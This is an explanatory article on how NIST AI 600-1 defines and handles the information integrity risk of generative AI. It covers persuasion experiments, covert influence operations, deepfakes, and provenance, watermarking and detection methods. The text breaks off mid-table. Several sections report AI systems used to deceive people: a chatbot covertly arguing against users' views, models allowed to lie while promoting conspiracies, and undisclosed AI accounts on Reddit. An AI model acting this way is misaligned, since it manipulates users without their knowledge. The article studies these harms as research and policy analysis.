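# Information integrity as a generative AI risk in NIST AI 600-1

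## What NIST means by information integrity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "information integrity" to mean the degree to which people can trust a piece of information, trace it to its source and check it. NIST also uses the phrase to name a risk. Generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) makes false and misleading material easy to produce and spread, and people who encounter enough of it may stop trusting true material too. The risk is the eighth of twelve in NIST's July 2024 guidance, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, or "the profile").

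NIST is an agency of the Department of Commerce. It develops measurements and technical standards, and it does not regulate AI companies. The profile builds on a more general document, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress called for in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. More than 240 organisations contributed to the AI RMF over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* web page. Its use is voluntary. Risk, in the AI RMF, combines how likely an event is with how bad its consequences would be, and the work of handling risk falls under four functions:

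- Govern: set the policies, roles and lines of responsibility. This function runs through all the others.
- Map: work out where and how a system will run, and what could go wrong there.
- Measure: test for those problems and track them.
- Manage: decide which risks to treat first, and treat them.

A profile applies these functions to one setting or technology. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to have NIST write one for generative AI. President Trump later revoked the order. The generative AI profile is also voluntary.

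NIST limited the profile to risks that already had empirical evidence behind them and set aside speculative risks from more advanced future systems, although the information integrity section does mention disinformation threats from "future GAI models trained on new data modalities" (GAI is NIST's abbreviation for generative AI). NIST also drew on an open public working group that covered governance, content provenance (the record of where content came from and how it changed), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. The steps that NIST suggests to organisations, which fill most of the document, mainly address these four subjects. Provenance was therefore a separate subject from the start, while the truth of content was covered only so far as pre-deployment testing touches on it.

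### The definition and where it came from

NIST defines the risk as a "lowered barrier to entry" to generating content, and to supporting its exchange and consumption, when that content "may not distinguish fact from opinion or fiction or acknowledge uncertainties", or when someone could use it for large-scale disinformation and misinformation campaigns. Content need not be false to qualify. A chatbot answer that mixes a fact and a guess without marking which is which would count, even if the guess turned out to be right. The risk's name can also mislead, because NIST names some risks, including this one, after what they threaten.

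Section 2.8 of the profile gives the longer definition. It defines information integrity as a "spectrum of information and associated patterns of its creation, exchange, and consumption", but NIST describes only the high end. High-integrity information can be trusted. It distinguishes fact from fiction, opinion and inference, states what is uncertain, and discloses how much it has been vetted. Readers can link it to its original source with suitable evidence. People can verify it, authenticate it and follow its chain of custody, meaning the record of who has handled it. It is also reliable and accurate, and gives a reasonable idea of when it may go out of date.

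Almost all of this wording comes from the *Roadmap for Researchers on Priorities Related to Information Integrity Research and Development* (2022), as NIST acknowledges in a footnote. The roadmap was published by the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies. *Inside the White House Roadmap for Information Integrity Research* (Bernard, 2023) dates its release to 30 December 2022 and describes its purpose as setting priorities for federal research funding. Its drafters consulted NIST and stressed that it was "not a policy directive". Nineteen months later, NIST used this wording to define a risk for companies to manage. The definition probably has no thresholds because it was written to guide research, and a researcher choosing a topic does not need to know how much integrity is enough.

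NIST kept all but one of the qualities that the roadmap lists for a single piece of information. It dropped NSTC's requirement that any signs of consensus accompanying a claim be authentic and accurately represent "the size and nature of support". This omission matters particularly for generative AI, because one person could use a language model to write 5,000 letters to a regulator, each giving an honest-sounding opinion in a different voice. The letters might contain no false statements about the world, but they would still mislead the regulator about how many people hold the view. The roadmap's requirement covers this deception directly, while NIST's text would cover it only through the phrase about disinformation campaigns or a later remark about content that impersonates others.

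NIST also left out the roadmap's account of a healthy information ecosystem, in which people have the critical thinking skills to judge the information they encounter. It left out the term "corrupted information" too, which the roadmap uses for content that is inaccurate, misleading, deceptive or inauthentically amplified and that may cause harm, whatever its author intended. NIST's one-sentence statement does not require potential harm, so harm is covered only by the AI RMF's general definition of risk.

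### Traceable is not the same as true

The definition reads as one standard, but its parts can pull against each other. Two invented items show how.

Suppose a town's water plant has failed. A worker there posts anonymously in a neighbourhood group that the plant is down and that people should boil their water until Friday. The post is true, but no link or document supports it. That afternoon, the company that runs the plant publishes an image of a notice saying that the plant is running normally and the water is safe to drink. The notice is false, but the image file carries validly signed metadata, which is provenance information with a cryptographic signature that would reveal any later tampering.

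| Part of the definition | True post, no source | False notice, valid signature |
|---|---|---|
| Separates fact from fiction, opinion and inference | Yes | No, it presents a falsehood as fact |
| Admits uncertainty | Has little to admit | No |
| Shows how much vetting it has had | No | No, the signature covers the file and not the claim |
| Links to its source with evidence | No | Leads to the company, but not to evidence about the water |
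| Is accurate and reliable | Accurate, though a reader cannot judge how reliable the writer is | No |
| Can be verified and authenticated | A water test would confirm it, but nobody can authenticate the writer | Authentic, and a water test would refute it |
| Has a clear chain of custody | No | Yes |
| Says when it may expire | Yes, on Friday | No |

Neither item has high integrity, but a reader who sorted them by signature alone would pick the notice and drink the water. NIST gives no rule for such cases. It does not weight the criteria, set a minimum, or rank accuracy above chain of custody. The opening phrase, that high-integrity information "can be trusted", does not help either, because the reader is trying to decide whether to trust the item.

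This matters because some parts of information integrity are easier to check than others. Software can verify a signature almost instantly, but someone has to test the water to find out whether it is safe. In its appendix on provenance, NIST writes that recording the origin and history of content makes it possible to determine its authenticity, and that such methods, together with other accountability mechanisms, can improve information integrity. Both statements are reasonable, but an authentic file can still contain false claims. The company's notice is authentic, but that doesn't establish that the water is safe.

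### Misinformation and disinformation

NIST divides false and misleading content by intent. Misinformation is false, inaccurate or misleading content that someone produces or passes on unintentionally. NIST ties disinformation to an actor with "the explicit intent to deceive or cause harm to others". Under the roadmap's slightly different definition, disinformation must contain false content, and whoever makes or spreads it must aim to change a particular audience's attitudes or behaviour.

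The distinction between misinformation and disinformation depends more on people's conduct than on content, so a single image can be both. A fake photograph of a flooded hospital is disinformation when someone fabricates it to cause panic, and misinformation when a worried parent forwards it to the school group. In *Generating Harms* (2024), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group in Washington, also argues that generative AI blurs the line, because material now travels fast and people share it before they check it. EPIC concludes that the impact is the same whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

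Intent mostly doesn't matter to the person who is deceived, but it does matter to an organisation deciding how to respond. A developer can ban an account that runs a propaganda campaign, but when a well-meaning user repeats a chatbot's mistake, the remedy is a more accurate model or a clearer warning.

A third term in the roadmap, malinformation, does not appear in NIST's section. It means accurate information that someone strategically spreads or slants to do harm, such as a real private message released the night before a vote. NIST's word "misleading" may cover the slanted cases, but it would not cover a message that is genuine, complete and in context.

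### Borders with the other eleven risks

Information integrity is hardest to distinguish from confabulation, NIST's word for false content that a model states with confidence, which most people call hallucination. Language models produce text by predicting likely next words, and the result is sometimes untrue. If a model invents a drug allergy in a patient summary and one doctor reads it, the problem is confabulation, but a statistic invented by a model and printed by three newspapers is an information integrity problem too. NIST connects the two risks, writing that generative AI makes unintentional misinformation easier, "particularly if the content stems from confabulations". Spread doesn't fully separate them, though, because NIST's section on confabulation also mentions users who "act upon or promote the false information".

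NIST's April 2024 draft of the profile listed twelve risks and more than 400 possible actions, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *US National Institute of Standards and Technology issues draft guidance on AI*. In its response to the draft, *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024), EPIC proposed merging confabulation and information integrity into a single category called "Information Manipulation". It argued that the two definitions covered "the same underlying risk", namely that people may take false or synthetic content for real. EPIC read the draft as reserving confabulation for developers' shortcomings and information integrity for what users do, through negligence or on purpose. The final text does not fit that reading, since NIST begins its account of information integrity harms with unintentional falsehoods and names the model's own errors as a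 source.

There is a fair case for keeping the two risks apart, as NIST did. *Confabulation* describes how an error arises, and a developer can measure it in a model before anyone outside the laboratory has used it. Countermeasures also differ. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, places AI hallucinations at the edge of what scholars count as misinformation and notes that remedies such as fact-checking often presuppose a communicator with intentions, which a model's error lacks. NIST also notes that non-factual images, audio and video are often just what the user wanted. A picture of the Pope on a skateboard, for example, is not a model error, but it becomes an information integrity problem when somebody passes it off as a news photograph.

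Information security is a separate risk with a similar name. Security specialists use "integrity" to mean that nobody has altered data or code without permission, and NIST uses the word in that sense when it discusses attacks on training data. Both the draft and the final profile list phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted sender to steal passwords or money, under information security. Yet NIST closes its discussion of information integrity with fraudulent content that impersonates others, a description that also fits phishing. It makes sense to separate the two risks by their target. An email that tricks an employee into giving up a password is an attack on a computer system, while a cloned voice telling voters that their polling station has moved targets what they believe.

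NIST covers deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic audio, video or images, often of real people, under two headings. Sexual images of children, and sexual images of adults made without their consent, fall under obscene, degrading and abusive content. Political and commercial fakes fall under information integrity. The difference is whether the harm depends on anyone being fooled. A fake speech does little harm once everyone knows it is fake, but a sexual deepfake can humiliate its subject even when it is labeled as fake.

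The other eight risks overlap with information integrity to varying degrees. Human-AI configuration includes over-reliance on machines, and a person who defers to a system will believe its errors more readily. Untraceable third-party data, part of the value chain risk, breaks the chain of custody before a model has produced anything. NIST discusses the use of a person's voice or likeness without permission under intellectual property, but this use may also deceive listeners. A wrong guess about someone's health is a privacy harm even if it never spreads. A model that gives everybody the same skewed answer falls under bias and homogenisation as well as information integrity. Hateful content does damage whether or not it makes any factual claim. Environmental impacts and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons hardly overlap with information integrity. Correct instructions for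 making a pathogen, for example, are dangerous because they are accurate.

In a footnote, NIST suggests one way organisations could group the twelve risks, based partly on the UK's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The groups are technical faults, misuse by humans, and harms to society as a whole. NIST lists information integrity only under misuse by humans, though section 2.8 also covers honest error and the loss of public trust, which is a harm to society. NIST could have listed it in more than one group, as it did with data privacy, which appears in all three. A company that assigned responsibilities by these groups would give information integrity to the staff who deal with abusive users, and they would not be looking for colleagues who copy a chatbot's invented figure into a press release.

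## How generative AI can damage the information people rely on

NIST describes the harm in steps, from cheaper false content, through targeting and realistic fakes, to a loss of trust in true evidence. It qualifies almost every step with "can", "could" or "may" and gives no figures for any of them. One step also need not lead to the next, since a propaganda office could eliminate its writing costs and still have no readers.

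### Cheaper content, same shortage of attention

Cheap production matters most if production costs were what limited false content. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by estimating what it costs to persuade a voter. It splits persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Felix Simon, who studies AI and society at Oxford, reports the result in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). Including the cost of reaching people, the estimate is $48 to $75 per persuaded voter with a chatbot, compared with $100 with ordinary campaign methods. A chatbot's text costs very little, so most of the remaining cost is probably for getting people to read it.

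Before the current models existed, sceptics doubted that generative AI would make misinformation much worse. *Misinformation Reloaded?* (Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, 2023) argued that more false content would change little, because it was already plentiful and most people consumed little of it. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, 2024) found no deceptive intent in half of the cases and judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

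Models have become far more persuasive since then, but Simon still holds that making them persuasive is easier than getting people's attention. The 2026 US midterm elections give this view some support. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements but acknowledged that the ads weren't very effective. A few campaigns also had chatbots text voters. In one of these campaigns, only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, or about two or three of every thousand voters targeted.

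Tadepalli also points out that Republicans did about 90% of the AI ad spending and lost, in races where polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weaker evidence than the reply rate, which measures the disputed step directly. Polls miss for many reasons, and nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the ads.

Attention is easier to get on a forum where people invite others to change their minds. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines an experiment in which researchers placed undisclosed AI accounts on such a forum on Reddit. The accounts used 34 personas and posted more than 1,500 comments in four months. Chatbots are a larger exception to the difficulty of getting attention, because their users start the conversation. A company that wanted to slant its own chatbot would already have an audience, while a campaign has to interrupt voters.

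### How far real influence operations have reached

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has published reports since 2024 on covert political campaigns that used its models. It grades each campaign on the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far the campaign's material spreads beyond the accounts that planted it. None of the five campaigns in the first report scored above two, according to Tadepalli, and many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

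Several later operations were no more successful. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, from June 2026, describes probably Chinese accounts that generated comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI put another operation, which spread false claims that ChatGPT user data had leaked, in Category One because it stayed on one platform and most of its posts drew little or no visible engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, from August 2026, describes a fake Israeli think tank with copied academic work and a "sovereignty" index that favoured Russia. The operation was elaborate but appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

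OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) covers a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented journalists. OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles under false bylines.

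AI may account for little of this reach. The Russian operators ran a front called the Social Research Center and recruited local staff, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published was these employees' own research. Their involvement gave the operation a credibility it could not have produced itself. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, but they mostly used it to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them make campaign content with its models.

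So the October case complicates Tadepalli's verdict, a month later, that such operations are "hilariously ineffective", but it supports the broader argument that distribution matters more than production. The record is also incomplete, because OpenAI can study only the accounts it catches. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from February 2026, notes that operators may use different companies' models at different stages, so a competitor's model could have produced some of the campaign material that OpenAI didn't see. Operators also have a reason to exaggerate their success when they write to their superiors.

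### Persuasion in one conversation

Current models are very persuasive once a person is paying attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Half of the conversations lasted more than 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

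| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. Forty-three of them then practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. After this practice they were slightly more persuasive, at 9.7 points, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

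Speed and length explain much of the AI's lead. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

AI changed behaviour too. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more on average, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more.

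Other studies have also found that generative AI can persuade people. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

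The evidence gives less support to NIST's concern about disinformation "targeted towards specific demographics". Argyle (2025) compared several kinds of AI persuasion and found little evidence that tailoring a message to its reader worked much better than one generic message. In a larger British study that Simon describes, with more than 42,000 participants and 19 models, tailoring again had little effect, while filling answers with facts had more. Argyle also found little gain from interaction, but the British study found conversations 41 to 52% more effective than static messages. Targeting might still help a propagandist choose whom to contact or write in a community's own language, even if tailoring the argument itself adds little.

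### From one conversation to a population

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers no longer detected an effect from the human persuaders, and they detected no effect on a new decision to donate. A shift of 1.9 points is still notable so long after a single chat, but it is much smaller than the effect that made the headlines.

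The average change in a population depends on how many people have the conversation, how far it moves them and how much of the change lasts. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% reply, as in the midterm example. If all 1,700 had a full conversation and moved by 12.9 points, the average across the 100,000 would move by about 0.2 points. Months later, with 1.9 points of change left per person, the average would be about 0.03 points. Even these are high estimates, because they assume that people who answer an unexpected text behave like paid volunteers.

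For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 participants a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points.

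The two papers' findings are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of spending a quarter of an hour on a political argument, while Velez and colleagues studied ordinary use, in which such arguments happened only as often as users had them. They conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

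That conclusion seems right for most political persuasion, but a one-point shift isn't always negligible. If half of an electorate used the same chatbot and the estimate carried over to votes, the result would move by about half a point, enough to decide a very close race. A chatbot might also have more chances to influence people on a subject they raise every day than on the one economic policy in the experiment. The experiment doesn't show either possibility, but both matter more for a company with hundreds of millions of users than for a propagandist with a few hundred fake accounts.

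### Errors that nobody intended

NIST also describes how false content can spread without anyone intending to deceive, when users believe a model's confabulations and pass them on. It says the downstream scale of this problem is difficult to estimate.

The persuasion experiments offer some evidence that users mostly don't notice when an AI's claims are false. In the Hackenburg study, accuracy varied widely between models, with some more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others far less. Yet the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be perfect) with participants' sense that the other party had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. These conversations were designed to persuade, so the figures may not apply to someone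 asking a chatbot about train times or a tax form.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was instructed to argue for or against it and allowed to lie. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. Participants also composed mock social media posts, which showed what they might pass on to others. Conversations against the conspiracy had a large positive effect on these posts, but conversations in favour had little effect.

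People may therefore believe a falsehood more readily than they repeat it. That would slow the unintended spread that NIST describes. However, a mock post about a conspiracy theory is a special case, because someone who would hesitate to endorse a conspiracy in public might readily copy a dull, plausible and wrong statistic into a report. Costello and colleagues also found that telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracies, which suggests that developers have more control over this step than readers do.

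### The Pentagon image

NIST's example of a realistic fake is an image that appeared on Twitter on Monday 22 May 2023 and seemed to show smoke from an explosion near the Pentagon. The account @Deltaone shared it at 10:06 a.m., and by 10:10 the US stock market had fallen 0.26%, according to The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter*. Two posts at 10:09 drew more than half a million views within a few hours, according to Business Today's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion sends jitters through stock markets* (2023). The Russian state broadcaster RT also shared the image. Business Today puts the fall in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, at 0.29% from Friday's close. TRT World says the disturbance lasted at least ten minutes and quotes a market commentator who thought trading machines had picked up the false news.

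The Arlington County Fire Department quickly corrected the claim, posting just before 10:30 that there had been no explosion, according to Kertscher, writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. PolitiFact also pointed out that the building in the picture was rectangular. Michigan Public (2023) quotes a joint denial from the fire department and the Pentagon's protection force. @Deltaone later said that the picture was fake.

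If the dip began at about 10:06 and lasted only about ten minutes, prices had recovered before the fire department's post. News desks may have debunked the image before then, or traders may have noticed that nobody else in a busy part of greater Washington was posting pictures of a fire. Snopes says only that the image "may have" caused the dip, which is reasonable because share prices often move by a few tenths of a percent without such news.

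The episode shows how quickly an image can spread when accounts with large followings repeat it. It also shows that a fake can plausibly do harm before anyone corrects it, at least where automated systems trade on headlines. It doesn't establish that generative AI was necessary, since a real photograph of a fire elsewhere with a false caption might have worked as well or better. The claim was also unusually easy to refute because it concerned a famous building with thousands of people inside. If a fake recording of a private conversation appeared the night before an election, officials would have no site to inspect and perhaps no neutral witness to ask.

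### Losing trust in true evidence

NIST introduces the Pentagon image just after saying that false content may erode trust in true evidence, but the image is a poor example of that. Some investors, or their software, acted on the fake and then, within minutes, on a true denial. If trust had eroded, investors would have ignored the fire department's denial or dismissed photographs of a real explosion the following week.

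To detect this harm, researchers have to measure belief in genuine items as well as in fakes. For example, a person shown 95 genuine videos and 5 fakes might believe 90 of the genuine ones and 4 of the fakes. After a warning about deepfakes, she might believe only 76 genuine videos and 2 fakes. If researchers counted only the fakes, the warning would seem to have worked, but it also led her to reject 14 more genuine videos.

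In survey experiments reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warnings about deepfakes did not help people spot manipulated political videos and made them more likely to think that real ones were fake.

Public figures can exploit such doubt by calling true evidence false. Scholars call the benefit they gain the liar's dividend. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025) with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation gained support when people had read about it, but the tactic largely failed when people had seen it on video.

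Those participants knew video mostly as something hard to fake. If that was why they kept believing recordings, that trust should weaken as convincing synthetic video becomes common, and the older result may understate how much a politician in 2026 could gain by dismissing a real video as fake.

Some evidence points the other way. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, corrections reversed the effect of conversations that had promoted conspiracies, so people whom an AI had misled would still accept accurate information afterwards. They also left the misleading conversations trusting AI more than people whose conversations had been truthful, so in that setting, at least, false content did not make people suspicious enough.

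## What NIST suggests organisations do, and how well it works

The profile lists its suggested actions in tables, sorted by the AI RMF's four functions, which are Govern (GV), Map (MP), Measure (MS) and Manage (MG). Each row gives an identifier, a sentence or two describing the action, and tags naming the risks it addresses. In the identifier MS-2.7-005, for example, 2.7 is the AI RMF's heading for security and resilience, and 005 marks the fifth action under that heading. Under each table, NIST lists relevant kinds of work, such as AI development or procurement, because a company that builds a model needs different actions from one that only uses it. NIST does not rank the actions, and organisations decide which ones apply to them.

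Of the 212 actions in the final text, 73 carry the Information Integrity tag.

| Function | Actions | With the tag | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | 58 | 15 | 26% |
| Map | 39 | 14 | 36% |
| Measure | 72 | 30 | 42% |
| Manage | 43 | 14 | 33% |
| Total | 212 | 73 | 34% |

About 45 of the 73 actions concern the provenance or transparency of content, or of the data behind it. The count involves judgement because a few of these actions mention provenance only as one item in a long list. Another action, MP-2.3-004, covers techniques for identifying synthetic content.

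Only three of the suggested actions deal directly with whether content is true. They are to compare a system's output with known correct answers (MP-2.3-001), to fact-check it (MP-2.3-003), and to filter out false content along with illegal and violent material (MG-3.2-005). The remaining 24 are more general, such as planning how to halt a dangerous system (GV-1.3-007) or keeping a record of errors and near-misses (MG-4.3-002).

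This balance reflects the working group's focus on provenance and suits some organisations better than others. An image service will find dozens of relevant actions, but a newspaper whose chatbot answers questions about local elections mostly needs to know how often the answers are wrong, and the tagged actions offer very little on that. Yet developers seem to have real influence over accuracy, judging by the conspiracy experiments of Costello and colleagues.

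The tags are also an unreliable way to search the tables. The Information Integrity tag is missing from MG-2.2-005, on checking output for "potential misinformation", and from MS-2.6-006, which covers requests for help with targeted impersonation. NIST tagged MS-2.5-003, on verifying the sources and citations in a model's answers, only for confabulation, although its definition of high-integrity information includes a link to the original source. It tagged fact-checking only for information integrity, so a team that searches for either risk alone will miss something useful. Some actions have the tag but little obvious connection to the risk, such as MS-2.2-003, on letting people withdraw consent to the use of their data.

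### Signing the file and marking the picture

An invented example shows how the provenance actions would work together. An image service called Heron generates a picture of a collapsed road bridge for a user designing a film poster. Someone else later posts the picture as news.

Heron starts by attaching signed metadata. This fits MS-2.8-003, under which an organisation keeps a tamper-proof record of each time someone generates, modifies or shares content. Heron's software uses a private key, which only Heron holds, to sign the image and a short statement that Heron made it with AI on 3 March. The resulting file contains the image, the statement and the signature. Anyone with Heron's public key can check that neither the image nor the statement has changed since Heron signed them. A separate company, called a certificate authority, confirms that the public key belongs to Heron. The Coalition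 for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a free specification for this process and for recording later edits.

Four months after publishing the profile, NIST reviewed these techniques in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (NIST AI 100-4, 2024). A valid signature does not make a statement true, as with the water company's notice, and the signing itself can go wrong. Thieves may steal the private key, particularly from devices such as cameras that have to store one offline. A certificate authority may issue a certificate to an impostor, and compromised software may sign a different file from the one the user meant to sign.

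Metadata can also reveal who made an image, when and where. NIST warns that this could enable human rights abuses in extreme cases. C2PA recommends that tools record this information only when users opt in, but it cannot force toolmakers to comply. In MS-2.2-002, NIST suggests that organisations document how provenance data affects privacy and consider removing personal details. Doing so would protect a photographer working under a hostile government, but also erase part of the chain of custody that NIST considers a feature of high-integrity information.

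C2PA has done most of the evaluation of its own specification, by listing ways it might harm people. Some outside experts have raised concerns about the specification's security and complexity. NIST points out that listing possible harms does not measure how much metadata helps, and calls for quantitative tests.

Heron then adds a hidden watermark, a pattern of slight changes to the picture that people don't notice but a matching detector can find. Some methods add the pattern to a finished picture, while others build it in as the model generates the picture. Either way, Heron can change only so much before the picture looks worse. Within that limit, it can repeat a simple signal many times, which makes the watermark harder to destroy, or store more information, such as which model made the picture.

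None of the 212 actions in NIST AI 600-1 is to add a watermark. GV-4.3-001 and MS-2.7-005 involve measuring how well watermarks and similar methods work, and GV-1.6-003 involves listing them in an inventory. NIST seems to assume that organisations will choose a method themselves. Watermarking also depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the model, because separate software usually adds the watermark, rather than the model itself.

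### What survives the upload

Somebody now posts the picture on a social media platform with a caption saying the bridge in their town has fallen. The platform strips the metadata, as many do, often to protect users' privacy, but leaves the watermark. Viewers cannot tell that the picture ever had metadata, so they have no reason to treat it differently from an ordinary photograph.

The closest action is MP-2.2-002, under which Heron would study how its system interacts with outside networks and look for places where provenance might break down. Heron could discover the problem this way, but it could not make the platform keep the metadata. A platform that only hosts other people's pictures might not think the profile applies to it.

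Heron can partly make up for the loss with a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the image. Heron stores the code in a database with the original metadata, and anyone who later finds the picture can recalculate the code and look it up. With an exact fingerprint, changing a single pixel prevents a match. A perceptual fingerprint stays similar after compression or cropping, so it works better for images that have been shared in ordinary ways, but it may also match a different, similar-looking picture. The method works only if Heron saved the record and the person checking knows where to look. In 2024, NIST found that such databases did not yet exist on a wide scale.

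### Looking for the watermark

A fact-checker at a newspaper sees the post and runs the picture through Heron's watermark detector. MS-1.1-002 covers this step, since it suggests tools for analysing provenance and verifying signatures. The detector takes the picture, sometimes with a secret key, and reports whether the watermark is probably there. A positive result is good evidence that the picture came from Heron. She learns little from a negative result, because the picture may be a real photograph, another company's model may have made it, or editing may have damaged the watermark.

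She may also need a different detector for each company's watermark. If Heron keeps its detector private, everyone has to go through Heron to use it. If it publishes the detector, more people can check pictures, but attackers can practise against it.

Watermarks survive everyday edits much better than deliberate attacks. NIST found that most of the schemes it reviewed were vulnerable to removal. It cites a mathematical proof that an attacker can remove any image watermark that stays close to the pixels of an unmarked original. The proof does not cover some watermarks that developers add during generation, but researchers have removed some of those too. Text is harder to mark because it has less room for a hidden signal. In passages of about 225 words, attacks could cut the detection rate to 20%, but they had only a slight effect in realistic tests on passages longer than about 400 words.

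These results come from studies published up to 2024, and newer schemes may do better. The studies also measure what a skilled attacker can do, but most people who share a fake are not trying to hide its origin. NIST leaves open how much the effort involved would deter malicious users.

Forgery may be the more serious problem for public trust. Researchers have put false watermarks on images, reducing detectors' performance by around 5 to 20%. In some tests on text, detectors wrongly attributed forged passages to another company's model 80% of the time. If someone added Heron's watermark to a genuine photograph of a collapsed bridge, the mayor responsible for it could point to the watermark and call the photograph fake, a technical version of the liar's dividend. MS-4.2-001, which covers regular testing against attempts to deceive provenance techniques, is therefore one of the more valuable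 actions in the tables.

For high-risk uses such as election security, NIST suggests layering several defences. Metadata can carry more detail than a watermark, but a watermark can survive an upload that removes the metadata.

### Scoring the picture itself

The fact-checker can also use a detector that examines only the picture and needs no help from Heron, as MP-2.3-004 suggests. It may look for visible mistakes, such as shadows that don't match the light, or for statistical traces that people can't see. It produces a score, usually the estimated probability that the picture is synthetic, and the operator decides how high the score must be for the picture to count as fake.

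Detectors do best on images from the generators that supplied their training data. In studies from 2022 and 2023 that NIST cites, detectors were right between 50 and 70% of the time on images from other generators. Both generators and detectors have changed a great deal since then, so these figures are a poor guide to current products. But the problem remains, because a new generator can appear at any time and fact-checkers rarely know which one made a picture. A single score for a whole picture is also a poor fit for some images, such as a real photograph from which someone has used AI to erase one car.

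Detectors' performance falls by 45 to 50% between academic tests and operational use, according to the web page for NIST's deepfake evaluation project. The agency is building harder tests in response. Its researchers start with very realistic faces of people who don't exist, then alter the images to try to fool detectors while checking that people still find them realistic. A detector that does well only on easy images should do noticeably worse on these tests.

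*Guardians of Forensic Evidence* (2024), by Guan, Zhang and Horan, describes NIST's work on evaluating detectors for forensic use, where a mistake could affect a court case. Awad and Iyer describe a 2025 NIST pilot that tests how well teams' systems can tell AI-generated images from human-made content, and draws lessons from both the generating and the detecting teams. NIST also plans guidelines that would train forensic examiners to test software themselves, in conditions similar to their cases. This seems sensible given the drop in performance, because a laboratory cannot assume that a vendor's published score will hold for blurry footage from a car park.

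### What a 5% error rate means

Of NIST's suggested actions, MS-2.7-005 comes closest to testing whether they work. It covers measuring the reliability of watermarks, signatures and fingerprints, including their rates of false positives and false negatives. The same measurements are useful for a detector that examines only the image, but they are easy to misread.

Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 images in a month, of which 200 (2%) are synthetic. Its detector catches 95% of the synthetic images and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones.

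| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Genuine | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

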